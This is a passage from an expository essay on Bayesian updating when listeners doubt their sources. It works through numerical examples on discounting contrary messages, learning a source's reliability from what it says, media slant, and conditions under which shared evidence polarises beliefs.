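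It is tempting to conclude that such a learner ignores disagreement and absorbs agreement. The table shows otherwise. At a conviction of 3 and an error rate of 0.2, a contrary message moves her by 0.013 and a supportive one by 0.003, so she responds about four times as much to the message she supposedly ignores. The same holds at every level of conviction, because multiplying F by the probability of the message gives

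Z(z) × F(z) = (1 − 2ε)φ(z)

and φ(z) is the same for z and −z. At a conviction of 3 she expects agreement with probability 0.80 and disagreement with probability 0.20. The products 0.80 × 0.0033 and 0.20 × 0.0132 are equal. The less probable message always moves her further, by exactly enough to make up for its rarity. This is the rule that a Bayesian cannot foresee the direction of her own change, applied to a score.

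Suspicion reduces the imbalance between a learner's responses to agreement and disagreement. At a conviction of 3, a trusting learner responds 740 times as strongly to disagreement as to agreement. With ε = 0.2 the ratio is 4, and it cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, the likelihood ratio of a single message. It falls to 1 only when the learner has no opinion or the source is uninformative. A highly convinced learner who suspects garbling therefore responds little to any message, and least to supportive ones.

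She can still become more extreme if she hears less disagreement than she expected. At a conviction of 3, her score stays the same on average if 20 per cent of the messages contradict her. If only 10 per cent do, the small steps towards her own side outweigh the larger steps away from it. The mix of messages that reaches her causes this, since she weighs each message correctly for the error rate she assumes.

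As with the tourist, only a trusting learner becomes more certain after every message. A suspicious learner becomes less certain when a message contradicts an opinion she holds with a conviction above 0.55. At ε = 0.2 and a conviction of 1, a disagreement raises the variance of her score by 25 per cent. So a contrary message that barely changes her score can still make it easier for the next message to change it.

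### When the disagreement keeps coming

Replacing the exact posterior with a single Gaussian preserves the mean exactly after one message, but it can understate the learner's doubt. A learner with a conviction of 3 and an error rate of 0.2 initially gives herself a 0.13 per cent chance of being wrong. After one message that contradicts her, that chance rises to 0.54 per cent under the exact posterior but only to 0.17 per cent under the Gaussian. Most of the new doubt lies in the far tail of the exact posterior, among weights that would reverse her opinion. The Gaussian has the right mean and variance, but it represents that doubt as a slightly wider spread around her old opinion.

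The loss compounds because each update starts from the previous Gaussian. Suppose she hears a series of contrary messages on the same issue, with independent errors. The table gives the probability that her original opinion is right, first under exact Bayesian updating and then for a learner who keeps only a Gaussian.

| Contrary messages | Exact updating | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
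| 1 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| 12 | below 0.001 | 0.31 |

The exact Bayesian changes her mind at the fifth message and the approximate one at the twelfth. By the fifth message, the exact distribution has two humps, one around her old score and a sharp one just past zero, where the weights barely imply the opposite answer. The approximate Bayesian's single bell curve cannot represent both humps. The tourist avoided this problem with the six residents by keeping track of every possibility.

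The approximate learner gets there eventually because each contradiction widens her distribution. If her uncertainty stayed fixed, she would need more than thirty messages. Fixed uncertainty matters for the 2015 model because its agents adjust their uncertainty only during an early "formative" period, then keep it fixed while they influence each other.

More data would not remove the problem. Opper showed that the Gaussian method eventually learns as fast as methods that store every example, but his proof covers smooth rules, where a small change in the weights only slightly changes the probability of a label. With flipped labels, that probability jumps from ε to 1 − ε as the score crosses zero. Opper and Winther point out that the posterior then does not become Gaussian even in the long run, in *A mean field algorithm for Bayes learning in large feed-forward neural networks*.

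The approximate learner changes her mind slowly partly because she distrusts her sources and partly because she keeps only a rough summary of her views and forgets the individual objections. If real people's memories are limited in the same way, they may well be as slow as she is. Limited memory would then explain part of their slowness, and a listener with the same doubts about her sources but a better memory would change her mind sooner.

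### The comparison with moral questionnaires

Caticha and colleagues compared their agents with about 15,000 Moral Foundations Questionnaires from the United States. The questionnaire measures how much weight a respondent gives to each of the five moral concerns, and respondents also placed themselves on a political scale. Haidt and his co-workers had already found that liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to the other three, while conservatives weight all five about equally.

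In the simulations, ρ represents an agent's experience. It is close to 0 for an agent that has exchanged few opinions in its formative period and approaches 1 as the exchanges accumulate and the agent's uncertainty, s, shrinks. Experience matters because the same score is a stronger conviction for a learner with less uncertainty. A score of 0.5 is a conviction of 0.5 if s is 1 and of 2.5 if s is 0.2. With no suspicion, the inexperienced learner responds about twice as strongly to disagreement as to agreement, and the experienced one about 160 times as strongly.

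In each run, 400 agents with the same ρ influenced their neighbours on a network. An agent considered a random new set of weights and accepted it if it lowered the total penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours. It sometimes accepted a set that raised the penalty, but less often at higher β, a parameter that the authors interpret as social pressure. Once the population had settled, the authors measured how closely each agent's weights lined up with a common direction that represents the issues under discussion. They computed the same measure for every questionnaire respondent, using the average weights of the most conservative group as the common direction. Then, for a given level of pressure, they looked for the value of ρ whose histogram came closest to that of each political group.

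Over a wide range of pressures, simulated populations with low ρ resembled conservatives and those with high ρ resembled liberals. Raising the pressure made the simulated liberals look more conservative. The paper compares this with reports that people exposed to the attacks of 11 September 2001 became more conservative. It also links ρ to a study by Settle and colleagues, in which people with two copies of a particular gene variant were more likely to be liberal if they had more friends when young. That study involved different people and counted friends, so the link is an analogy.

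The histograms differ mainly in how widely opinions scatter, and the authors chose ρ, which controls the scatter, separately for each group. Part of the ordering was also likely in advance, because conservatives should lie closest to a direction defined by the average conservative. The fit is therefore weaker evidence for the learning rule than one might expect from the number of questionnaires.

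The resemblance to conservatives and liberals is not evidence about discounting. The paper does not fit an error rate or state which one its simulations used. The contrast between disagreement and agreement that it associates with liberals is present when messages are perfectly reliable, and suspicion makes it smaller. At ε = 0.2, the experienced learner's ratio falls from 160 to just under 4. The same researchers' earlier models, which set the weight on agreement by hand and did not include suspicion, produced similar resemblances. The questionnaires also record each person's views only once. To test whether people with strong convictions disregard contradiction, researchers would have to measure a conviction, deliver a contrary message from a source of known reliability, and measure the conviction again.

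## Learning how far to trust a source from what it says

The board member assumed that one in five of her colleague's answers would be inverted, and nothing he said could change that figure. Most listeners start without such a figure and estimate it partly from what the source says, so a single message can change their opinion of both the claim and the source.

### An alarming claim on television

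In a textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined three viewers watching a Mr N declare on television that a common drug is unsafe. All three are sure he would say this if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about how likely he would be to say it if the drug were safe.

| Viewer | Belief that the drug is safe | Chance Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Belief after the broadcast |
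|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A and C start with the same opinion of the drug but end with very different ones. A thinks Mr N is honest, so she changes her mind. C thinks he would stir up trouble whatever the facts, so C learns nothing about the drug when he does.

Jaynes gives each viewer a fixed opinion of Mr N, so they learn only about the drug from the broadcast. Suppose a fourth viewer, also 90 per cent sure that the drug is safe, gives even chances to A's opinion that Mr N is honest and C's opinion that he is a troublemaker. An honest Mr N would raise the alarm with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and a troublemaker would do so with probability 0.991. After the broadcast she gives him a 10 per cent chance of being honest, and she still thinks it 82 per cent likely that the drug is safe.

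A fifth viewer has the same doubts about Mr N but had given the drug only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. Although Mr N has told her what she already believed, she lowers her probability that he is honest from 0.50 to 0.47, because an honest man was very likely to raise the alarm but a troublemaker was almost certain to. Mr N could improve his reputation with these two viewers only by calling a drug safe.

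### One message, two opinions of the source

Mr N's garbling is a slant, since he errs in only one direction. If a bad source instead gets things wrong in either direction, a listener does come to trust a source more when it agrees with her. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure of a claim and Bob gives it a probability of 10 per cent. Both think a source is good with probability 0.6. If it is good, its yes-or-no messages are true 90 per cent of the time, and if it is bad, they are true only 20 per cent of the time. The source asserts the claim.

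The claim is true or false and the source is good or bad, so there are four possibilities. For every possibility, Alice and Bob each multiply their prior probability by the chance that the source would assert the claim if that possibility held.

| Claim | Source | Chance it asserts the claim | Alice before | Alice's product | Bob before | Bob's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Good | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.486 | 0.06 | 0.054 |
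| True | Bad | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| False | Good | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| False | Bad | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.36 | 0.288 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.596 | 1 | 0.404 |

Dividing by the totals gives the new probabilities. Alice's belief in the claim is now (0.486 + 0.072)/0.596 = 0.936, and Bob's is (0.054 + 0.008)/0.404 = 0.153. Both have moved towards the message. The probability that the source is good is now (0.486 + 0.006)/0.596 = 0.83 for Alice and (0.054 + 0.054)/0.404 = 0.27 for Bob, although they agreed about the source before the message.

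The likelihood ratio for the claim is 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, for both Alice and Bob, where 0.62 is the source's average reliability (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). A source known to be right 62 per cent of the time would have shifted each of their beliefs in the claim as much as this one did. Uncertainty about a source therefore doesn't change how its first yes-or-no message affects belief in the claim, but it does allow the listener to learn about the source as well.

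What they learn depends on their belief in the claim, written h. A source with reliability r asserts the claim with probability

h·r + (1 − h)(1 − r) = (1 − h) + r(2h − 1)

This increases with r if h is above one half and decreases if h is below it. A listener's trust therefore rises when the source says something she already thought more likely true than false, and falls when she thought it more likely false. At h = 0.5 the message gives no evidence about the source. The average reliability Bob assigns to the source has fallen from 0.62 to 0.39, which is worse than a coin toss, so a later message from it about something else would make Alice more confident in its claim and Bob less confident.

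Bob raised his log-odds on the claim by 0.49 and lowered his log-odds on the source being good by 1.41. His opinion of the source changed more because he was fairly sure the claim was false but not at all sure about the source. Before he heard from the source, he had no reason to expect his trust to fall on average, because a denial would have raised it to 0.83.

The calculation uses the message once, to update beliefs about the source and the claim together. Judging the source first and then weighing its claim by the revised opinion counts the message twice. Bob would lower his trust to 0.27, conclude that the source is right only 39 per cent of the time, and count its assertion as evidence against the claim. His belief would fall from 0.10 to 0.066, while Alice's would rise to 0.969, whereas correct updating moves them in the same direction. Economists have modelled mistakes of this general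 kind. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, describe a model by Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) whose agents use Bayes' rule to judge an expert's quality but not when they then revise their beliefs about the facts.

### What a worse source would have said

The rule that trust rises when h is above one half comes from assuming that a bad source is equally likely to be wrong whether the claim is true or false. In the random-answer model that Henderson and Gebharter take from Bovens and Hartmann, an accurate source asserts the claim with probability h and a guesser asserts it with probability a. If ρ is the probability that the source is accurate, then after a "yes"

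new ρ = ρh / (ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

Trust rises if h is greater than a. With ρ = 0.6 and a guesser equally likely to say "yes" or "no", Alice's trust rises to 0.73 and Bob's falls to 0.23, much as before. But suppose the claim is so odd that a guesser would assert it only one time in fifty. Bob, who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance, now raises his trust in the source to 0.88 and his belief in the claim to 0.89, because he thought a guesser was even less likely to assert the claim than it was to be true. If a guesser says "yes" nine times out of ten, Alice's trust does not change when the source agrees with her.

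A listener should ask whether an unreliable source would be more likely than a reliable one to say what she heard. Whether she disagrees with the message is only a rough guide to this.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply the same reasoning to newspapers. A newspaper is either high quality, and always right, or normal, and right with some lower probability. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information or poor judgement. Suppose a reader puts a probability of 0.7 on one of two answers, thinks a normal newspaper is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives this newspaper an even chance of being high quality. A high-quality newspaper will report the answer she expects with probability 0.70, and a normal one with probability 0.7 ×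 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. An expected report therefore raises her probability that the newspaper is high quality to 0.53, and an unexpected one lowers it to 0.44.

These changes are small, but the paper's owners can foresee them. In the model, a normal paper that wants a good reputation starts to suppress some findings that would surprise its readers. If readers never learn the truth, the slant grows until the normal paper reports the expected answer as often as a high-quality paper would, which is 70 per cent of the time in this example. This requires it to misreport 21 per cent of its surprising findings, which lowers its accuracy from 80 to 78 per cent. Its readers can then no longer learn anything about its quality from its reports. So readers who sensibly discount surprising news give publishers a reason to misreport it, even though the readers want only the truth.

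The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and it disappears above a certain probability. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of foreign wars. A competing newspaper can have the same effect by exposing a false report.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, object that this earlier model is essentially static and that differences in trust cannot last in it. In their own model, learners follow many topics and never find out the truth about any of them. They judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe is unbiased.

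Even an excellent source will match the learner's conclusions poorly if her own reasoning is poor. Suppose her conclusions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A perfectly accurate source will then have a correlation of 0.1 with her conclusions, and she will be right to treat such a weak match as a sign of perfect accuracy. Now suppose her reasoning also leans slightly conservative, so that her conclusions have a correlation of 0.05 with the conservative position on each topic, and that neither side's positions are closer to the truth on average. A partisan outlet whose reports have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with the conservative position will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 with her conclusions. If she does not know which position is the conservative one, she will judge this outlet perfectly accurate too. Her slight bias causes a large error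 in her trust because her conclusions are only weakly correlated with the truth.

### Doubting the description of a source

Sources often come with a description: a test is 90 per cent accurate, say, or a referee is strict. Noor and Yang consider a listener who believes such a description only partly. She has some alternative idea of how the messages arise, and when she hears one she uses

probability of the message = τ × its probability under the description + (1 − τ) × its probability under the alternative

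She works this out for each possible state of the world and then applies Bayes' rule. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, is her trust in the description. The example of Alice and Bob has this form, with the description "right 90 per cent of the time", the alternative "right 20 per cent of the time" and τ = 0.6.

Noor and Yang derived this formula by starting with conditions that together amount to Bayesian updating with complete trust and removing one, which they call homogeneity. It requires that only the ratios between a message's probabilities matter, so making the message a thousand times rarer in every state of the world changes nothing. One of the conditions they kept is that if a person would prefer the same bet under either of two descriptions of the source, she should still prefer it when she does not know which description applies. They proved that anyone who satisfies the remaining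 conditions must update as if by the formula, with one level of trust and one alternative for all the descriptions a given source might offer.

In their example, somebody receives a text message that seems to come from a sibling and asks for money. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the sibling is in need. A sibling who texts often would send such a message with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.05 if not. Another sibling, who nearly always telephones, would send it with probabilities 0.00015 and 0.000015. The ratio is 10 to 1 in both cases, so a completely trusting recipient would conclude both times that the chance of need is 71 per cent. Now let her allow a 1 per cent chance that a scammer is at work, who would send the message regardless. For the sibling who texts often, the chance of need is 68 per cent and the chance of a scam is 7 per cent. For the sibling who telephones,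 the chance of need stays at 20 per cent and the chance of a scam is over 99 per cent. The same evidence about the sibling's finances has almost no effect when it arrives in an unlikely way. (Noor and Yang point out that somebody with a different alternative in mind could react the other way, and take an unusual text as a sign of an emergency.)

The formula also produces a form of confirmation bias. Suppose Alice and Bob's source is in fact good, and they doubt it more than they should. If the claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, as Alice believes, the source will assert it with probability 0.82. Her belief would become 0.936 after an assertion and 0.847 after a denial, so it would average 0.920. The same calculation from Bob's starting belief gives an average of 0.080. Neither of them expected their belief to change on average, but an onlooker who shared either one's starting belief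 and knew that the source was good would expect that person to become more convinced. This happens because their doubt leads them to expect more contradiction than a good source would give, and to discount the contradictions they hear.

The term "confirmation bias" may overstate the result, because the two averages rest on different assumptions about whether the claim is true. Whether it is true or false, Alice and Bob hear the same message and move in the same direction. If the claim is true, a good source will raise Alice's belief to 0.927 on average and Bob's to 0.145. The bias also depends on the direction of their mistake about the source. Noor and Yang show that if the alternative describes the source as more accurate than it is, both when the claim is true and when it is false, listeners move too far and strong opinions soften on average. If the alternative overstates the source's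 accuracy in one case and understates it in the other, everybody drifts towards the same conclusion, whatever they believed at first.

### Matching rules for opinion and trust

A learner with many connected opinions can also revise its trust in a source. In the 2026 model by Caticha and colleagues, each learner has a distrust score for every speaker as well as weights on the issues. The score has a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and variance. A score of zero means the speaker is wrong half the time, a negative score means the speaker is usually right, and a positive score means the speaker is usually wrong.

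Two numbers determine the response to a message. One is z, the learner's conviction, with a minus sign if the message contradicts her. The other, written u here, is the mean distrust divided by the square root of one plus its variance, and the error rate she expects is Φ(u). (The model also adds one to the variance when it calculates conviction, because the learner is not sure that she has understood the issue in the same way as the speaker.) The probability she gave to the message before hearing it is

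Z = Φ(z) + Φ(u) − 2Φ(z)Φ(u)

which counts the two ways of hearing it: either she is right and the message is inverted or she is wrong and it is not, for a contradiction, and the reverse for an agreement. The pushes on her opinion and on her distrust are

push on opinion = [1 − 2Φ(u)] · φ(z) / Z

push on distrust = [1 − 2Φ(z)] · φ(u) / Z

Swapping z and u turns either rule into the other. The push on opinion is the earlier model's modulation function with ε replaced by Φ(u), so a message's effect on her opinion depends on the error rate she expects, as it did for Alice and Bob. The push on distrust depends in the same way on how likely she thinks she is to be wrong.

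The table gives both pushes for a speaker she expects to be wrong 20 per cent of the time (u = −0.84).

| Message | z | Push on opinion | Push on distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees, strong conviction | −3 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Disagrees | −2 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Disagrees, weak conviction | −1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Disagrees, as unsure of herself as of the speaker | −0.84 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Disagrees, very weak conviction | −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
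| No prior opinion | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Agrees | 2 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

When a speaker contradicts an opinion the learner holds strongly, at z = −2, the push on her distrust is 1.25 and the push on her opinion is 0.15. She is surer of her opinion than of the speaker, so she mostly blames the speaker. When her conviction is below 0.84, she is less sure of her opinion than of the speaker, so she mostly changes her opinion. If she expects the speaker to be wrong 80 per cent of the time, agreement at z = 2 pushes her distrust down by 1.25 and pushes her opinion, by 0.15, away from the view they now share.

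To get the change in each score, the model multiplies the push on it by the score's variance and divides by the square root of one plus that variance. Suppose her distrust and her score on the issue both have variance 1, and she hears the contradiction at z = −2. Her conviction falls from 2 to 1.86, and the error rate she expects from the speaker rises from 0.20 to 0.41. If she has known the speaker for years, and the variance of her distrust is 0.1, the same push raises the expected error rate only to 0.23. So when Caticha and colleagues state that the less certain of the two changes more, they measure certainty by how far each score lies from zero. Her distrust of a speaker she knows well can be close to zero, and then the push on it is strong but the change is small because the variance is small.

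### When the order of messages matters

Bob's table of four possibilities contains his belief in the claim and his trust in the source. It also shows that the two are linked once the source has spoken. Before the source spoke, the probability that it was good was 0.6 whether the claim was true or false. Afterwards, the probability is 0.054/0.062 = 0.87 if the claim is true and 0.16 if it is false.

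Suppose an expert whom Bob knows to be right 95 per cent of the time then asserts the same claim. If Bob has kept the table, he multiplies the entries where the claim is true by 0.95 and the others by 0.05. His belief in the claim rises to 0.78. The chance that the first source is good, which had fallen to 0.27, recovers to 0.71, because that source now appears to have been right about a claim he had doubted.

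Now suppose he has kept only his belief in the claim, 0.15, and his trust in the source, 0.27, and treats the two as unrelated. The expert still raises his belief in the claim to 0.78. But his trust stays at 0.27 because he no longer connects the claim to the source, even though his distrust came from the source making a claim he now believes.

| Order | Belief in the claim | Trust in the source, full table | Trust in the source, summary only |
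|---|---|---|---|
| Source first, then expert | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Expert first, then source | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the expert speaks first, the summary does no harm, because the expert's message is evidence about the claim alone and creates no link between the claim and the source's reliability that Bob could lose. When the source then speaks, Bob already thinks the claim is probably true, so he trusts the source more for asserting it.

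The order of the messages makes no difference to an exact Bayesian, because each message multiplies each entry in the table by a fixed number, and the order of multiplication does not change the result. This holds if the chance of each message depends only on the facts and the kind of source, not on what others have already said.

Caticha and colleagues' learner keeps the kind of summary that is not enough for Bob. It stores one bell curve for its weights and a separate one for its distrust of each speaker, and after every message it discards any link between them. Its opinion of a speaker therefore depends on what it believed when the speaker spoke, and later discoveries about the issue cannot directly revise that opinion.

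Noor and Yang's listener avoids the problem in another way. She treats each message as a fresh draw from her mixture of the description and the alternative, so the order of the messages cannot matter and she carries no trust over from one to the next. That suits a newsroom where any report might come from a careful or a careless writer, but not a single speaker whose reliability is a lasting trait. If Alice and Bob's source checks the same claim twice, independently, and asserts it both times, Bob should raise his belief from 0.10 to 0.18, because a bad source would probably be wrong both times. If the two assertions come from separate sources of uncertain quality, he should raise it to 0.23.

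Bob could repair his summary by remembering what the source said and reassessing the source whenever he learned more about the claim. Keeping track of every link between claims and sources instead soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no claims and ten sources that may each be good or bad, a table of every combination has more than a million entries, compared with twenty in the summary.

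## When the same messages drive two people apart

When the source asserted its claim, Alice's belief rose from 0.90 to 0.94 and Bob's from 0.10 to 0.15, even though Bob lost most of his trust in the source. Their beliefs can polarise only if the same message raises one and lowers the other.

The likelihood ratio determines whether that can happen. Let L be the message's likelihood ratio as each person assesses it. Alice and Bob polarise when

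L(Alice) > 1 > L(Bob), and Alice's belief starts no lower than Bob's

or when the same holds with the names exchanged. If Alice starts lower than Bob, the same two ratios send them towards each other. The starting beliefs appear in neither ratio, so being sure that a claim is false does not turn evidence for it into evidence against it.

Two people can have likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1 if they disagree about what the message indicates. For example, one doctor might think a test is usually positive for sick patients, while another thinks it is usually positive for healthy ones. It is harder to say whether people who agree on how the evidence works can still polarise.

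### Where the disagreement has to enter

Jern and colleagues answer this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a node for each uncertain matter and an arrow from each node to whatever depends on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The two people may assign different probabilities to the roots, the nodes that no arrow points to, but they must agree on the arrows and the other tables.

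Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether the town is short of money. A town short of money is more likely to close its museum on Mondays, so they also disagree about the museum. A stranger's answer about the museum depends only on its opening hours. Alice and Bob therefore agree on how likely the stranger is to say "closed" if the museum is open on Mondays, and how likely if it is shut. These two probabilities determine the likelihood ratio, so Alice and Bob have the same ratio and their beliefs move in the same direction.

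The argument holds for a network of any size if every path from a root to the message passes through the claim. Jern and colleagues put such networks in Family 1. They consider eight networks, each with a claim, a message and at most one further factor. Five belong to Family 1 and can never produce contrary updating. In the other three, which make up Family 2, the further factor has a path to the message that bypasses the claim, so people who disagree about that factor can disagree about what the message is evidence for.

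The simplest network in Family 2 has two separate causes of the message. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, gives an example in which two managers, Alice and Bob, consider Carol for promotion and see from her résumé that she appears in a directory of notable people. If the directory is reputable, it lists a qualified person with probability 0.9 and an unqualified one with probability 0.1. If it is disreputable, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, because only unqualified people pad their résumés with it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the directory is reputable, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is not. The listing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.14, or 5.9, for Alice and 0.18/0.46, or 0.39, for Bob. Alice's belief that Carol is qualified rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and Bob's falls from 0.40 to 0.21.

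In another network, the further factor influences both the claim and the message, and the claim has no direct effect on the message. Suppose two economists learn from an independent study that a bill will probably increase government spending. Alice thinks more spending helps in a recession, and Bob thinks it does harm. With the probabilities in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Alice's belief that the bill is good policy rises from 0.66 to 0.79 and Bob's falls from 0.34 to 0.21. Both economists trust the study equally, so beliefs can polarise even when nobody discounts the source.

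This second kind of network cannot produce contrary updating if the further factor has only two states, v₁ and v₀, as a short calculation shows:

P(message | true) − P(message | false) = [P(message | v₁) − P(message | v₀)] × [P(v₁ | true) − P(v₁ | false)]

The shared tables fix the signs of both brackets. The second is positive if the claim is more probable under v₁ than under v₀. Alice and Bob must therefore agree on the direction. This result does not apply to the economists because their further factor has four states: either view of spending may be correct, and the bill may or may not increase spending.

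In the last network, the further factor influences both the claim and the message, and the claim also influences the message. Alice believes in a Christian universe, in which Jesus is probably divine and his followers can expect persecution. Bob believes in a secular one, in which Jesus is probably not divine but would protect his followers if he were. After both observe that Christians suffer persecution, Alice's belief that Jesus is divine rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and Bob's falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

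Jern and colleagues tested whether such cases need carefully chosen numbers by assigning random probabilities to each network 20,000 times. The simulated pairs moved in opposite directions in 10 to 23 per cent of trials, except in the two-state case, where the calculation rules this out. Contrary updating therefore does not require carefully chosen probabilities, but these percentages do not estimate how often it happens in real life, because random probabilities are not a sample of the situations people meet.

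Half of those pairs moved apart and half moved together. A network that makes one outcome reasonable also makes the other reasonable. If hearing a message raises the higher of two beliefs and lowers the other, not hearing it would have brought them closer, because a Bayesian's belief must move in the opposite direction when the message doesn't arrive. This symmetry conflicts with a common view in psychology, which Jonathan Baron put in a textbook, that mixed evidence should bring beliefs towards the middle.

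### Why distrust alone does not reverse a message

Like the directory's reputation, a source's reliability affects the message but need not be connected with the claim, so the network allows polarisation. A single message will still move every listener towards it as long as each thinks the source is right more often than wrong.

Suppose a listener thinks that the source may be one of several kinds. Kind k has probability pₖ and is right with probability rₖ, whether the claim is true or false. Her opinion of the source does not depend on whether the claim is true. Let R be the average reliability she expects, the sum of pₖrₖ over all the kinds. Then

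P(source asserts the claim | true) = Σ pₖrₖ = R

P(source asserts the claim | false) = Σ pₖ(1 − rₖ) = 1 − R

so the likelihood ratio is R/(1 − R). If her belief in the claim was h, Bayes' rule changes it by

h(1 − h)(2R − 1) / [hR + (1 − h)(1 − R)]

Every term is positive if R is above 0.5 and h is strictly between 0 and 1. The listener's prior affects the size of the change but not its direction. A listener who has a prior of 0.001 and expects a reliability of 0.62 raises her belief to 0.0016 when the source asserts the claim. Any two listeners who meet these conditions will move in the same direction, however much they disagree about the claim or about how far above 0.5 the source's reliability lies. They can polarise on a single message only if one of them puts R below 0.5.

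In the random-answer model, a single report never lowers a listener's belief in the claim it supports, because a bad source is at worst guessing. Henderson and Gebharter show that one report therefore never polarises two people on the claim, whatever their priors about the claim and the source, although it can polarise them on the source's reliability.

### Two sources that contradict each other

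The result changes if the two people hear more than one source. In Henderson and Gebharter's main example, the first source says "yes" and the second says "no". Alice gives the first source a 0.6 chance of being reliable and the second a 0.4 chance, while Bob does the reverse. Both think an unreliable source says "yes" with probability 0.4. The table gives their beliefs after each report.

| | At the start | After the first source says "yes" | After the second says "no" |
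|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Each report moves both people in the direction it points. Alice gives the "yes" a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and the "no" a ratio of 1/2.11, which multiply to 2.25. Bob's ratios are 2.67 and 1/3.5, which multiply to 0.76. Together, the two reports raise Alice's odds and lower Bob's, so they end further apart than they began.

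Nothing in the calculation depends on their having disagreed about the claim. If both start at 0.5, Alice ends at 0.69 and Bob at 0.43, so different trust is enough to separate two people who held the same opinion. Different opinions of the claim are not enough. For anyone, the two reports together raise belief if

[ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁)] / a > [ρ₂/(1 − ρ₂)] / (1 − a)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the listener's trust in the two sources and a is the probability that an unreliable one says "yes". If she trusts both sources equally, ρ cancels, and the direction depends only on whether a is below or above one half. All listeners who trust the two sources equally will then agree on the direction, even if some of them trust both sources far more than others do.

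Henderson and Gebharter also calculate how often polarisation would occur if every combination of trust levels were equally probable. When a is 0.5, half of the combinations raise a listener's belief and half lower it. Two people with different starting beliefs then polarise in a quarter of cases, when the one who started higher rises and the other falls. In another quarter, they move towards each other. Polarisation is never more common than this, because moving a away from 0.5, or adding more reports on one side than on the other, makes the two people move in the same direction more often.

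If Alice and Bob swap starting beliefs but keep their opinions of the sources, Alice rises from 0.25 to 0.43, Bob falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and the gap narrows. The original example gives Alice both a high prior and more trust in the source that agrees with her, but nothing in the model connects the two. If such pairings were accidental, contradictory reports would bring as many pairs of people together as they drove apart. For the reports to drive more pairs apart, something has to link people's opinions to the sources they trust. Learning about a source from what it says can provide that link.

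### From one claim to the next

Alice and Bob both began with a trust of 0.6 in their source. After it asserted the first claim, Alice's trust rose to 0.83 and Bob's fell to 0.27. Suppose the source now asserts a second claim, unrelated to the first, to which both assign a probability of 0.5.

Bob now expects an average reliability of 0.39, and Alice expects 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.78. Because both started with a belief of 0.5 in the second claim, their new beliefs equal these averages, so Alice's rises to 0.78 and Bob's falls to 0.39. They agreed about this claim and about how good and bad sources behave, and they heard the same two messages, but they now disagree about the second claim as well as the first.

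Bob moves away from the message because the average reliability he expects from the source has fallen below one half, which happens once his trust drops below 0.43. With these numbers, this happens to anyone who initially gave the first claim a probability below about 0.27. A listener who gave it 0.30 would also lose trust in the source, but would still move slightly towards its message on the second claim.

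Bob also has to believe that a bad source is wrong more than half the time. A source that is wrong 80 per cent of the time must either know the truth and hide it or make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. If a bad source merely guesses, and so is right half the time, Alice's trust after the first claim is 0.71 and Bob's is 0.35. Alice then expects the source to be right with probability 0.78 and Bob with probability 0.64, and their beliefs in the second claim rise to those values. Their beliefs are now 14 points apart, but both have moved in the same direction (parallel updating). Even if Bob trusted the source very little, its claim would still raise his belief slightly.

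Adding a second source brings back the polarisation, even if nobody believes that a source misleads. In the coin-toss version, suppose one source asserts the first claim and another, equally trusted, denies it. The two messages cancel, so Alice's belief in the claim stays at 0.90 and Bob's at 0.10. But Alice now gives the asserting source a 0.68 chance of being good and the denying source a 0.28 chance, while Bob gives them the reverse.

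The same two sources then disagree about the second claim. The source that asserted the first claim asserts this one too, and the other denies it. Alice expects the first source to be right 77 per cent of the time and the other 61 per cent. If she treats the two messages separately, the assertion multiplies her odds by 3.4 and the denial divides them by 1.6, which together multiply her odds by 2.14. The exact factor is 2.11, because she should also take into account that the two sources cannot both have been right about the first claim. Her belief in the second claim rises from 0.50 to 0.68, and Bob's falls from 0.50 to 0.32.

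Neither of them expects either source to do worse than chance, and each would have moved towards either message alone. They polarise because each trusts the source that previously agreed with them more than the other source. This is the pattern of trust that Henderson and Gebharter's model requires but does not explain. People who disagree about one question can therefore come to disagree about an unrelated one if the same sources address both.

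### When the claim bears on the honesty of its supporters

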